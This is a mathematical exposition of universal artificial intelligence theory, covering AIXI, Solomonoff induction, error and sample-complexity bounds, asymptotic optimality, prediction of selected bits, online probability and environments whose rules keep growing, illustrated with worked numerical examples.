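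The universal mixture predicts the agent's inputs very well. Until the lock opens, these inputs are a row of zeros whose complexity grows only like log k. If the rules take 140 bits to describe, the total squared error is at most about 49, however long the agent keeps failing. But choosing well also requires accurate predictions for the actions the agent doesn't take, and this guarantee doesn't cover those.

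### One irreversible choice

Hutter's other example, HeavenHell, consists of two environments with two actions, 0 and 1. In one environment, choosing 0 in the first cycle brings a reward of 1 in every cycle, and choosing 1 brings no reward in any cycle. In the other environment, the rewards are reversed. Later actions have no effect.

Both sets of rules are very short, and an agent that knew which one applied would collect 2^32 rewards. An agent that doesn't know gets nothing in one of the two environments, whichever action it picks. If it flips a coin, it gets half the maximum on average in each. More intelligence would not help, because the agent sees the evidence only after it has made the decision.

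Hutter therefore considers a more lenient measure. It compares each action with what an informed agent would do after the same history and counts a wrong decision as one error, however much reward it loses. A wrong choice in HeavenHell is then one error instead of 4.3 billion lost rewards. Hutter claims, without proof, that AIXI's share of wrong decisions would tend to zero in every environment "of relevance".

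### When the history contains the combination

Suppose the agent also has a camera, and a note with the combination hangs on the wall. Once the camera has recorded the note, a short program can read the combination from the history. The rule complexity K(μ) is still 140 bits, but the conditional complexity K(μ | history) is very small. Hutter uses this to defend the exponential bound. If a theorem limits an agent's errors to about 2^K(μ), then the limit on its future errors should be about 2^K(μ | history), since the agent is in the same position as one that started with the history as background knowledge.

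The note doesn't have to be complete for this to make a large difference:

| Bits of the combination still unknown | Trials needed at most | Time at 25 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 1,400 years |
| 30 | 1.1 × 10^9 | 1.4 years |
| 20 | 1.0 × 10^6 | 12 hours |
| 10 | 1,024 | 41 seconds |

The argument requires that enough information about μ appears early in the history, which Hutter says one has to show, ensure or assume. The information can be in any form, even one that would take a real computer a very long time to decode, because K ignores computing time. But the lock alone doesn't provide that information, since a lifetime of 2^32 failed trials narrows the combination by only 0.006 bits. The information must also arrive while the agent can still use it, and in HeavenHell a note found in the second cycle comes too late.

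The agent may also have to act to get the information. In one of Hutter's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two options, each with a fixed cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally likely at first. It tries the first option and finds that the cost is 2. The second has an expected cost of 2.5, so an agent that considers only the next cycle stays with the first option forever. Trying the second option once costs an extra 0.5 on average, but with a probability of one quarter it saves 1 in every later cycle. The trial therefore lowers the expected total cost if more than two cycles remain after it.

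A teacher can speed up learning by giving richer feedback. If each failed trial revealed whether the right combination was higher or lower, the agent would need at most 40 trials. Hutter proposes something similar for complicated games such as chess, where a single reward at the end may be too little to learn from. The teacher would rate about half of the agent's moves as good and half as bad, because each rating then carries the most information. Showing the agent examples of good games would provide even more information.

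For pure prediction, Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, proved a result of this kind. For any history x, any continuation y and any computable μ,

log₂ (μ(y|x) / M(y|x)) ≤ K(μ|x) + K(length of x) + constant

where M is Solomonoff's predictor. The left side is the extra surprise from now on, which limits later prediction errors as in the original bound.

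Their example is a camera that shows the same 512 × 512 picture forever, in 24-bit color. If the picture is patternless, K(μ) is about 6.3 million bits, and Solomonoff's bound allows millions of errors. Anyone who has seen the picture a few times would expect it again, and the new bound reflects this. After the first picture, K(μ|x) is close to zero, so the bound allows only a small constant number of further errors.

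No proof can entirely remove the term for the length of the history. A sequence of l zeros followed by ones forever shows why. Given the first l zeros, the rules are very short, since a program can count the zeros and switch to ones at that point. But the history was also all zeros at every earlier cycle, and nothing distinguishes this cycle from those. The predictor therefore gives the first 1 a probability of at most about 2^(−K(l)), which for a typical l of around a million means a surprise of at least 20 bits.

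Chernov and colleagues therefore define a version of conditional complexity in which a program may read the history but can't use the point where it ends. This definition replaces the length term with one that is small for histories typical of μ.

The difference matters a great deal for an agent whose bound is exponential in complexity. If the agent in the picture example never saw the picture and learned only whether its guess was right, it might have to try every possible picture. Seeing the picture once reduces the number of errors to a constant. But Chernov and colleagues warn that small corrections to a complexity also end up in the exponent. After about 2^24 cycles, describing the length of the history can take up to 33 bits, and a factor of 2^33 exceeds the agent's lifetime.

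### Learning which of N environments is real

In *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013) calculated how long learning takes if the agent knows only that its environment is one of N arbitrary environments. They discount a reward t cycles ahead by a factor of γ^t. The sample complexity is the number of cycles in which the agent's expected discounted reward is more than ε below the best achievable from that point. A bound on this number must hold with probability at least 1 − δ.

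Their algorithm, MERL, keeps a list of environments that are still plausible. In each cycle it looks for the way of acting whose predicted value differs most between two of these environments. If the difference exceeds ε/4, the agent acts that way and compares the reward it gets with the two predictions. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, such a test lasts about 900 cycles. Otherwise, the agent does what is best in the first environment on the list, since the remaining disagreements hardly affect its reward. MERL drops an environment when its predictions of reward have been wrong by too much in total. It can't count how often one state follows another, as other algorithms do, because no history occurs twice.

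Apart from constants and minor logarithmic factors, the number of suboptimal cycles is at most

N / (ε²(1 − γ)³) · log²(N / (δε(1 − γ)))

Lattimore and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general. Their proof uses essentially a noisy lock, in which one of N actions leads to a reward slightly more often than the rest. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the fraction is 10^8 for each environment, so a noisy lock with 2^40 combinations would take on the order of 10^20 cycles. There are roughly 2^n programs of up to n bits, so a number of cycles proportional to N is again exponential in the length of the rules.

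An infinite class is also learnable if every environment in it gives nearly the same value as one of a finite set of environments, for every history and every way of acting. The class of all computable environments does not meet this condition, and no agent has a finite sample complexity for the whole class.

These are worst cases. In a world with a limited number of recurring states, the experience an agent needs grows at most with the square of that number, although the general bound would grow exponentially with it. Learning about one state in such a world rules out many possible environments at once, while a failed combination rules out only one.

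### Agents that stop exploring

We can still require an agent to behave well eventually, without limiting how long that takes. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions of this requirement. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a class, its expected discounted reward approaches the best achievable from its current position. For a weakly asymptotically optimal agent, only the average shortfall over its life has to approach zero, so it may keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rare.

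Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly optimal in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010 by proving that AIXI eventually stops exploring. According to Lattimore and Hutter, Orseau's result covers every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior.

A simplified version of one of their constructions shows how this can happen. An agent with γ = 0.99 chooses between "up", which always gives a reward of 0.5, and "down", which gives nothing. A second environment is the same, except that the 29th "down" in a row, and every "down" after it, gives a reward of 1. If rewards are scaled so that getting 1 in every cycle is worth 1, always choosing "up" is worth 0.5. Trying 29 "downs" is worth about 0.75 if the second environment is real and 0.37 if it isn't. A Bayesian agent tries this only if it gives the second environment a probability of at least one third. Otherwise it chooses "up",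 and since both environments respond to "up" in the same way, its probabilities never change. If the second environment is real, the agent can lose a third of the achievable reward forever, even though the world's rules are very short.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic agent is strongly optimal for any computable discounting. In the first environment, a strongly optimal agent would have to stop making long runs of "down" after some cycle T, because each run gives up too much reward. It would then miss the reward in an environment that rewards these runs only after T.

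Weak optimality is possible with a fixed γ. One agent that achieves it usually does what is best in the first environment on a list that fits its history, but in cycle k it starts a burst of about log k random actions with probability 1/k. The bursts take up a shrinking share of its life, but they keep occurring and getting longer, so any short sequence of actions comes up eventually, though this can take a long time. In 2^32 cycles the agent can expect about 23 bursts, and the probability that 29 random actions are all "down" is one in 537 million.

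No deterministic computable agent is even weakly optimal, because a program can run the agent and reward whatever it doesn't do. Even uncomputable agents can fail if they look ahead in proportion to their age. To find the hidden reward, such an agent may have to explore without a break for as long as it has already lived, and doing this repeatedly would use up a fixed share of its life.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, avoided the first impossibility result by using random choices. An agent that explores with probability 1/t in cycle t explores less and less but never stops, so there is no cycle T after which a reward can be hidden from it. Their agent, Inq, considers plans of every length and is more likely to follow those from which it expects to gain more information. Its prior leaves only a finite amount of information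 to gain, so its exploration tends to zero. They prove that Inq is strongly optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, provided that it doesn't become more and more farsighted.

Simpler changes also help. In Thompson sampling, an agent picks an environment at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if that environment were real. Cohen and colleagues report that Thompson sampling gives weak optimality in all computable environments, but not strong optimality. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) shows that for a finite class of environments, it is enough to be optimistic about which one is real, whereas a Bayesian agent can fail even if it gives every one a positive probability.

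All these guarantees measure an agent's performance from its current position, even if its own mistakes put it there. In HeavenHell, every agent is strongly optimal from the second cycle on, because its actions no longer make any difference. *AIXIjs* (2017) adds that in an unknown world with traps, an agent can be asymptotically optimal only if it explores so boldly that it eventually falls into one. Sample complexity has the same flaw. Lattimore and colleagues point out that an agent could keep its count of suboptimal cycles low by jumping straight into a trap.

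Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp, a weakly optimal agent with added phases of exploration, has to take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Hutter had proved that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter show that the same is true of every agent when the class contains all computable environments. They conclude that AIXI has no meaningful optimality result left that is independent of the choice of universal computer, and they leave open what a good optimality criterion would be.

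## A simple rule inside an arbitrary stream of data

The random table had no short rule for any of its entries, but a world can also have a short rule for only some of an agent's inputs. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, give the example of telling color films from black-and-white ones. Suppose an agent sees a series of films. After each film, it predicts the film's label, which is 1 for color and 0 for black and white, and then receives the actual label.

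If the films arrive as uncompressed pixels, a program of perhaps 1,000 bits can produce the labels by checking whether any pixel has unequal amounts of red, green and blue. A program that gives realistic probabilities for the films themselves would have to be far longer, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov remark that it isn't clear what "realistic" would mean. Such a program may not exist, for example if someone picks the films to confuse the agent. The compressibility assumption can therefore fail for the whole history even though it holds for the labels given the films.

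Solomonoff's bound grows with K(μ), and μ must cover both films and labels. The true label is certain once the film is known, so all of the predictor's surprise at a label counts as extra surprise. The total probability that the predictor gives to wrong labels is therefore at most K(μ) · ln 2 on average. If the distribution over films takes a billion bits to describe, this limit is about 693 million, so an agent that sees ten thousand films could be wrong about every label without exceeding it. If no program can calculate the distribution, the bound doesn't apply.

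### Every second bit repeated

In the smallest example of this kind, someone chooses the odd bits of a sequence freely, and each even bit repeats the bit before it, as in 00 11 11 00 11. In 2009 Hutter listed this case among the open problems of universal induction. He wrote that "every child" would soon predict the even bits, but nobody knew whether Solomonoff's predictor would.

If the odd bits come from a fair coin, the universal mixture learns that each even bit repeats the odd bit before it, because a program of about a hundred bits describes the whole source. The regret bound holds for any data, but it doesn't guarantee this learning when the odd bits are arbitrary. Consider a predictor that gives even odds on every odd bit and assigns probability 1 to the next bit repeating it. The mixture's total surprise exceeds this predictor's by at most about a hundred bits, but that total includes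 the odd bits. If the mixture's surprise on the odd bits is a thousand bits lower than even odds would give, the bound allows about 1,100 bits of surprise on the even bits. If that gap grows without limit, the bound puts no limit on the errors on the even bits.

Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) that Solomonoff's predictor does learn the pattern. Their theorem covers any program that, for every possible history, either predicts the next bit or abstains. If the program's predictions are always right on some sequence, then the probability that Solomonoff's predictor gives to the bits the program predicts tends to one, whatever the other bits are.

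The proof looks at the programs that print the history so far and then a wrong bit. One can run any program, compare its output with the rule and stop it at the first violation. The violation marks the end of the output, so such a program describes a finite string in the same way as the programs that define K. If x is the history including the correct bit, all these programs together have a weight of at most about 2^(−K(x)), and so

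error ≤ constant · 2^(−K(x)) / M(x)

The denominator M(x) counts every program whose output starts with x, including those that print forever. Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky proved in unpublished work in 2010 that the ratio tends to zero along every infinite sequence.

This result requires a correction to the predictor that hardly matters elsewhere. Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities that M gives to 0 and 1 add up to less than one. The correction divides each probability by their sum. Lattimore and colleagues proved that without it, the probability of the repeated bit can fail to converge to one.

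To show this, they construct a history after which most programs print nothing more. They choose a number n and calculate M from below. Whenever the probability of the history followed by 0 or 1 rises above 2^(−n), they extend the history with the other bit. Each extension rules out at least 2^(−n) of probability, so there are at most 2^n extensions. The two possible continuations then have a combined probability of at most 2^(1−n). But the history has a probability of at least about 2^(−K(n)), since n is enough to describe it. For n = 100, this is many billions of times larger. Almost all of the probability therefore belongs to programs that print nothing after the history. Joining such histories for larger and larger n, and writing every bit twice, gives a sequence on which the uncorrected predictor keeps predicting that the data will end, though it still gives the repeated bit at least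 some fixed positive probability.

The proof did not show how fast the errors shrink. Lattimore and colleagues asked whether the total error is at most a constant times the complexity of the rule, as it is when the whole sequence is computable. They also left open whether the theorem extends to rules that give only probabilities, as when labels are wrong 1% of the time.

### How fast the errors shrink

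In November 2026 Bauwens and Kuznetsov showed that the summed error can be infinite. For some sequences of repeated bits, there are infinitely many lengths N at which the errors on the even bits add up to at least a constant times

log N / log log N

This growth is very slow. Ignoring the constant, the expression is about 7.5 for a history of 2^40 bits and 12.7 for 2^80 bits. They also proved that the sum never grows faster than about (log N)² · (log log N)², times a factor that depends on the pattern. The summed error can also grow without limit when an agent predicts labels, even if the correct label is always 0. For example, this could happen to an agent that sees only black-and-white films if the films come in an unfortunate order.

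The result changes if larger errors count for more. For any power γ above 1, the sum of error^γ over the fixed bits is finite on every sequence, and it is at most of order

k^(2γ) · 2^(γk)

where k is the length of a program that recognizes the pattern. Both results can be true because many small errors can have an infinite sum while their squares do not. If the error on the n-th label were 1/n, for example, the errors would add up to about 14 after a million labels and would keep growing, but their squares would never add up to more than 1.65.

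A predictor that always bets on the more likely bit loses only when its error is at least one half. Because the squared errors on the fixed bits have a finite sum, only finitely many errors there can be that large. The predictor therefore eventually stops losing bets on the fixed bits, even on the worst sequences. A predictor that instead guessed at random according to the same probabilities would make infinitely many wrong guesses on those sequences.

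Because the sum is finite, the errors also tend to zero, which proves convergence without relying on the unpublished theorem. But the bound is exponential in k, like the bounds for the lock, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether a polynomial bound holds for all patterns.

They did find a polynomial bound for classifiers, the rules that assign a label to each input. If a k-bit program computes the label within a fixed computable time limit, the sum of error^γ over the labels is at most of order

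k^(1+γ) · (log k)^(2γ)

The constant in front depends on the time limit.

### The game behind the proofs

The proofs use a game that Andreev and Kumok (2014) introduced for a related problem in *The sum 2^{KM(x)-K(x)} over all prefixes...*. Alice and Bob play on the infinite tree of binary strings, in which every string x branches into x0 and x1. Alice places weights totaling at most one on strings. Bob sends one unit of flow from the root into the branches, and no string can pass on more flow than it receives. The players may increase their weights and flows but never reduce them. Alice wins if the sum of (weight/flow)^γ along some path exceeds an agreed limit s.

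Alice's weight on a history represents the programs that break the pattern at that point, and Bob's flow represents the probability a predictor gives the history. Their ratio is the predictor's error. If Alice announced all her weights in advance, Bob could win with γ = 1 and s = 1 by dividing the flow at each branch in proportion to the weights beyond it. But M is only computable from below, so the weights appear gradually, and Bob must commit his flow before he has seen them all.

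Alice can exploit this when γ = 1 and s = 1. She starts with a weight of 1/4 on each of the strings 0 and 00. Bob has to send at least 1/2 to the string 0 to keep the sum of the two ratios at or below one. If he sends more than 1/2, Alice places her remaining 1/2 on the string 1, where less than 1/2 of the flow can still go, so the ratio there exceeds one. If he sends exactly 1/2, he has to pass all of it on to 00. Alice then places her remaining 1/2 on 01. Bob can send at most another 1/2 there, so the ratio at 01 is at least one. The ratio at 0 is still at least 1/4, so the sum is at least 5/4.

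Alice can push the sum past any limit by nesting this trick inside itself. Each repetition gains less as the sum grows, so the tree depth she needs grows exponentially with s. The summed error therefore grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the depth. To turn her strategy into a theorem, Bauwens and Kuznetsov let Bob play the successive approximations of M. Alice's moves are then computable, so M gives the continuations that break the pattern at least a constant fraction of the weight she gives them, and its errors add up along her winning path.

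If γ is above 1, Bob can win for a suitable s. For each whole number i, he allows fewer than i(i+1) · 2^i points on any path to have a ratio above 2^(−i). When Alice creates too many such points, he sends a little more flow to the last of them. This flow passes through all the others, so a small amount lowers many ratios at once, and one unit is enough for the whole game. The points with ratios between 2^(−i) and 2^(1−i) then contribute at most i(i+1) · 2^i · 2^((1−i)γ) to the sum. For γ = 2, these bounds add up to 32 over all i, but for γ = 1 they are 2i(i+1), and their sum is infinite.

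Here Alice plays the approximations of M, and Bob's replies form a predictor that a program can compute from the pattern. This predictor has weight about 2^(−k) in the mixture, which gives the exponential factor.

Classifiers avoid this factor because they all make predictions at the same places. There are fewer than 2^k programs shorter than k bits. Suppose we always predict the label that most of the remaining programs give. Each time the true rule gives a different label, at least half of the remaining programs are eliminated, so this can happen fewer than k times. Bauwens and Kuznetsov use this idea to divide the possible histories into k groups and let Bob play one game for each. His strategy then works for all the rules at once and doesn't need to contain the true one. Because of the time limit, a program can list all the candidates without waiting forever for one that never halts.

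### Whether the sun will always rise

Bauwens and Kuznetsov apply their result to an old question about induction. Suppose an observer records a 0 every morning the sun rises. After N zeros, the probability Solomonoff's predictor gives to all later records being 0 tends to one as N grows. This is because the probability it gives at the outset to a run of N zeros falls toward a positive limit, so when N is large, further zeros can lower it only slightly.

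Now suppose the observer also gets an arbitrary bit from a black box before each sunrise. For some sequences of these bits, the predictor's summed error on the sunrises is infinite. The probabilities it gives to each future sunrise, as the bits are revealed day by day, then have a product of zero, however many sunrises the observer has already seen.

The observer never expects the sun to fail to rise tomorrow, since the error for the next day tends to zero. If the error on day n were 1/n, the observer would put the risk after a million days at about one in a million per day. But it would assign a probability of one half to a failure before day two million, and over an unlimited future it would consider a failure certain. An observer who received random bits instead of the black box's bits would become confident that the sun will rise forever.

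Bauwens and Kuznetsov give several reasons for caution about this interpretation. The product uses bits that the observer doesn't yet have, so it isn't an ordinary expectation about the future. No program can compute such a sequence of bits, and every computable distribution assigns probability zero to the set of all such sequences. If the films come from some computable process, even a very complicated one, the summed error on the labels is therefore finite with probability one. It can still be very large, because the bound then includes the complexity of the films.

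### Treating the films as given

Their remaining objection is that someone who knows which bits to predict could use a different predictor. *On-line probability, complexity and randomness*, by Chernov, Shen and colleagues, develops the theory behind such a predictor and gives the example of a referee who tosses a coin before each game of a tournament. We would be suspicious if a simple function of the earlier games always gave the result of the toss. But there may be no probability distribution for the games, only one for the coin given what has happened so far.

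An online probability assigns probabilities only to the bits b_n that someone wants to predict and treats the other data x_n as given. It satisfies two conditions:

P(x_1, b_1, ..., b_(n−1), x_n) = P(x_1, b_1, ..., b_(n−1))

P(..., x_n, 0) + P(..., x_n, 1) ≤ P(..., x_n)

The first condition means that the probability does not change when a film arrives. The order of events still matters, because a program may read x_n only after it has produced b_(n−1). Chernov and colleagues point out that a rule that finds the winning lottery numbers in the previous day's newspaper would discredit the lottery, but finding them in the next day's paper would not be surprising.

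There is a universal online probability, which is at least a constant fraction of every other online probability that a program can approximate from below. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that its summed error on the labels is at most k · ln 2 plus a constant, whatever the films are. The proof is the same as for a single computable sequence, except that the films add nothing to the total surprise because they leave the probability unchanged. The total is therefore the surprise of all the labels together, which is at most about k bits.

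The ordinary mixture does worse because the films also change the weights of its programs. A program that gives wrong labels can gain weight by predicting the next film well. In the online version, only the labels affect the weights. For a rule of 1,000 bits, and leaving out the unknown constants, the three guarantees are:

| Guarantee | What it limits | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixture, any computable pattern | Sum of squared errors | 10^614 |
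| Ordinary mixture, classifier with a time limit | Sum of squared errors | 10^13 |
| Online probability, any computable classifier | Sum of errors | 693 |

Only the last is useful to an agent that sees ten thousand films.

Chernov and colleagues report Andrei Muchnik's construction of a sequence that is not random, even though its odd bits look random to anyone who knows all the earlier bits, and so do its even bits. *Asymmetry of the Kolmogorov complexity of online predicting odd and even bits* (2013) shows that the online complexities of the odd and even bits can add up to almost twice the complexity of the whole sequence.

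The online method also requires specifying in advance which bits to predict. Bauwens and Kuznetsov note that it fails if several overlapping patterns matter, or if the data determine which bits matter. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) avoids this problem with a different approach. An ideal comparison predictor would follow the rule on the labels and copy the mixture's predictions everywhere else. It would differ from the mixture only on the labels, so the regret bound would limit the mixture's errors there. But the ordinary mixture does not include this predictor, because no program can generally approximate the mixture's predictions from below.

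Kusum therefore gives the programs access to a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that use the same device. The oracle may answer at random in borderline cases, which avoids the contradiction in Putnam's argument. The rival then belongs to the mixture, and the total surprise on the labels is at most the length of the rule plus a constant. The same predictor works for every choice of bits. Kusum also proves that when a rule gives only probabilities, or upper and lower limits on them, the predictions converge to the permitted range with probability one.

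### An agent's own actions

An agent's history also contains its actions, which the environment's rules don't determine. Hutter's mixture treats the actions as given and assigns probabilities only to the inputs, so it is an online probability with actions in place of films. In a deterministic environment with 140 bits of rules, such as the lock, the summed error on the inputs is therefore at most about 97 plus a constant, however the agent chooses its actions. This matters because AIXI's actions are uncomputable, so a distribution that also covered them might not be computable even when the environment is very simple.

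Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examine an agent that predicts its own actions as well as its inputs. AIXI treats itself as outside its world, like someone playing a video game, but the same physical laws would govern a real agent's actions and inputs. Their variant, joint AIXI, therefore applies Solomonoff's ordinary predictor to the whole history of actions and inputs. Its actions then change the weights of the candidate worlds, because an action is evidence for any program that predicted it.

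In one simple environment, the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives the same bit as its reward, so each bit appears twice in the history, first as an action and then as a reward. For some sequences of actions, the uncorrected predictor gives the full sequence of correct rewards a probability that tends to zero, whereas Hutter's mixture keeps it above a positive constant. With the correction for programs that stop, the predictions converge in every deterministic environment, but Bauwens and Kuznetsov showed that the summed error can still be infinite.

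These failures require someone to choose the actions adversarially. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions, and Wyeth and Hutter say nobody knows whether it would ever choose a harmful series of them.

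## A world in which new rules keep appearing

Unlike the films in the previous example, which needed no rules, the world in Hutter's third statement follows definite rules at every moment. But it keeps adding new ones, so K(μ_k), the complexity of the distribution behind the first k inputs, grows without bound.

Taken literally, this is true of every world, even a fair coin. A program for μ_k gives the probabilities of series of exactly k inputs, so anyone who has the program can work out k. K(μ_k) is therefore at least K(k) minus a constant, and K(k) tends to infinity. The growth is slow, because K(k) is at most about 33 bits for numbers around 2^24. It is also uneven, because some numbers, such as those of the form 2^(2^j), are far simpler than their neighbors, as *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) explains. For a coin, K(μ_k) therefore rises and falls with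 k, although the coin itself doesn't change.

A better measure leaves out the cost of naming k. Let C_k be the least complexity of any computable environment that agrees with μ for the first k cycles:

C_k = min { K(ν) : ν is computable and ν = μ for the first k cycles }

Two environments agree for k cycles if they give the same probability to every series of up to k inputs, whatever the agent does. An environment that agrees for k + 1 cycles also agrees for k, so C_k never falls as k grows. For a fair coin, C_k stays at about a hundred bits. In any world, C_k and K(μ_k) differ by at most about K(k), because one can calculate μ_k from k and the environment whose complexity is C_k, and adding coin flips after cycle k turns μ_k into an environment for all time.

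### When rule complexity stays bounded

Hutter doesn't use C_k, but a short counting argument shows when it stops growing: C_k stays bounded exactly when μ is computable.

If a program calculates μ, it agrees with μ for every k, so C_k never exceeds K(μ). For the converse, suppose C_k never exceeds c bits. There are fewer than 2^(c+1) programs of at most c bits, and for each k at least one of them agrees with μ for k cycles. Since there are infinitely many values of k, some program p must agree with μ for infinitely many of them. For any cycle j, p agrees with μ for some k greater than j, and therefore for the first j cycles. So p agrees with μ in every cycle, μ is computable, and K(μ) is at most c.

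The argument adapts an old result about single sequences. *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010) states that a sequence is computable if and only if the decision complexity of its prefixes is bounded. Decision complexity, which A. A. Markov and D. Loveland introduced, is the length of the shortest program that outputs the bit at any given position in a string.

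If new rule complexity keeps appearing forever, no program computes μ, so K(μ) is infinite and Solomonoff's limit no longer bounds the cumulative prediction error. Hutter's phrase from 2000, computable "though not finite", makes sense if "computable" refers to each stage separately, because a different finite program can describe the world up to each cycle.

### A guarantee for the first k cycles

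A weaker guarantee survives. Let ν be the simplest computable environment that agrees with μ for k cycles. Its weight in the universal mixture is 2^(−C_k), so for every history x of up to k cycles

ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−C_k) · ν(x) = 2^(−C_k) · μ(x)

The rest of Solomonoff's proof adds up the errors cycle by cycle, so one can stop it at cycle k. For one-bit inputs this gives

Σ_(t≤k) E[(ξ(0 | x_1...x_(t−1)) − μ(0 | x_1...x_(t−1)))²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · C_k

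where both probabilities also depend on the agent's actions. The average error per cycle is at most 0.347 · C_k / k, which tends to zero if C_k grows more slowly than k.

Suppose the world contains a table with 1,000 rows, each holding one bit from a coin flip. In each cycle the agent names a row and receives its bit. The table is a rule of about 1,000 bits. From time to time, on a schedule that a short program can state, the world replaces the whole table with a new one. After 2^24 cycles, the limits are:

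| New table at cycles | Tables so far | C_k in bits | Limit on average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 8, ... | 25 | 25,000 | 0.0005 |
| 1, 4, 9, 16, ... | 4,096 | 4.1 million | 0.085 |
| 1, 101, 201, ... | 167,773 | 168 million | 3.5 |

Giving even odds on every bit produces an average error of only 0.25, so the bound of 3.5 is useless. A tighter bound wouldn't help much, because the agent can ask about only 100 of the 1,000 rows before the table changes, and if it asks about a new row each time, its error stays at 0.25. An agent that always asked about the same row would do far better, but the bound has to hold for every way of acting.

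When new tables appear at square-numbered cycles, the gap between changes grows. The first 500 or so tables disappear before the agent could have seen every row, while the last ones remain for about 8,000 cycles. An agent that asks about unseen rows whenever there are any has an average error of about 0.057, which is not far below the limit of 0.085.

The compressibility assumption can hold even if the rules grow in proportion to time. Hutter's agent exchanges 2^16 bits in each cycle. A new 1,000-bit rule every 100 cycles adds an average of ten bits per cycle, about 0.015% of the data. The rules always stay thousands of times shorter than the history, and the average squared error is at most about 0.00005 per bit. This limit doesn't shrink with time, because the agent always has about the same amount left to learn.

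Hutter's loss bound also holds for a finite time with C_k in place of K(μ). Suppose the agent only bets on each answer, someone else picks the rows, and 1% of the answers are wrong at random. Over 2^24 cycles, an observer who knows every table loses about 168,000 bets. If new tables appear at cycles that are powers of two, the universal predictor loses at most about 142,000 more, so its error rate is at most 1.85%. If they appear at cycles that are square numbers, the bound guarantees only that the error rate is at most 43%, which is hardly better than guessing.

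New rules can also add so little complexity that the universal mixture can easily predict an uncomputable world. Suppose the input in cycle t is 1 if the t-th program on some fixed list eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. No program can calculate this sequence, so C_k grows without bound. But the first k inputs can be calculated from k and the number of the first k programs that stop. One can run all k programs until that many have stopped, and the rest must run forever. At k = 2^24 the two numbers take about 66 bits. If the procedure takes another hundred bits, the mistake bound allows fewer than 200 wrong predictions in 17 million.

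### What the agent loses

In a computable world, the predictions of ξ converge to the true probabilities. If C_k is unbounded, only their average quality is guaranteed to improve. When new tables appear at the powers of two, the agent faces up to 1,000 unknown bits after every change, and the changes become rarer but never stop.

*On Sequence Prediction for Arbitrary Measures* proves that this loss is unavoidable for arguments based only on how much probability a predictor gives to the true history. The proof uses an endless sequence of ones and a predictor that gives even odds at rare times. The probability it gives to the sequence halves at each of these times, so spacing them far enough apart makes that probability fall as slowly as desired. The predictor is still off by one half infinitely often.

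*Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) gives the general condition for success on average. Suppose a predictor always assigns a history of length k at least a fraction c_k of its true probability. If c_k falls more slowly than exponentially, the error, averaged over time and possible histories, tends to zero. Exponential decline doesn't guarantee this, because a predictor that treats every bit as a fair coin assigns every string of k bits at least 2^(−k) times its true probability in any world, yet never learns anything.

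For the universal mixture, c_k is 2^(−C_k), so the condition is again that C_k grows more slowly than k. If c_k falls only as a power of k, the average over time tends to zero with probability one as well as in expectation. This stronger condition holds when new tables appear at the powers of two, because 2^(−C_k) is roughly k^(−1000).

### Change times and similar rules

The schedules above were simple. If the changes come at unpredictable times, a program also has to list those times, but for tables of this size the list adds little to the program's length. Listing 24 changes at arbitrary points in 2^24 cycles takes about 500 bits, compared with 25,000 for the tables. The list takes 55,000 bits for about 4,100 changes and 1.36 million bits for 168,000. In each case the list is at most 2% of the length of the tables.

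The times of the switches matter more when the agent already knows the rules. Suppose the world switches between two tables, on average once every 100 cycles. After the agent has learned both, each switch adds only the 8.1 bits needed to state when it happens. The limit on the average error is then about 0.028 instead of 3.5.

A new rule also takes fewer bits to describe if it resembles an old one. If each change flips a single row, a program needs about ten bits to specify the row. With one such change every 100 cycles, the limit on the average error falls from 3.5 to 0.035. If each change flips ten rows, specifying them takes 78 bits and the limit is 0.27, slightly worse than predicting even odds. A return to one of 25 earlier tables takes fewer than five bits to specify. In general, C_k grows by about the complexity of the new rule given the old ones, as with the lock whose combination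 was partly known. It stops growing if a short program generates all the tables, although an observer with limited computing power may never discover that program.

### Old rules that appear late

A rule that first appears in cycle 2^31 may have been part of the world's program from the start. For example, a program of fixed length could use one table before that cycle and another afterwards. K(μ) then includes both tables from the beginning, while C_k includes the second only once it takes effect. C_k eventually reaches K(μ) and stays there, whereas in a world with endless new rules it keeps growing.

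Any finite history is compatible with a program whose rules have all appeared, a program with more rules still to appear, and a world that no finite program describes, so an agent can't tell which case it is in. The difference doesn't affect the guarantee for the first k cycles, which depends only on C_k.

C_k can therefore give a useful guarantee even when K(μ) doesn't. Suppose the world's program is a billion bits long, but only a million of those bits matter during the first 2^24 cycles. With one-bit inputs, the limit on average squared error based on K(μ) is about 21, which is too high to be useful, while the limit based on C_k is 0.021.

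Late rules also show why it matters that a single environment has to agree with μ at every cycle up to k. Vereshchagin (2019), in *Descriptive Complexity of Computable Sequences Revisited*, discusses a more lenient measure, the length of the shortest program that prints the first n bits of a sequence when given n. The program can be different for each n. If programs of at most some fixed length are enough for all n, the sequence is computable, by a theorem attributed to A. R. Meyer. But the shortest single program that works for every n can be much longer, and Vereshchagin cites a proof that no computable function of the lenient measure bounds its length.

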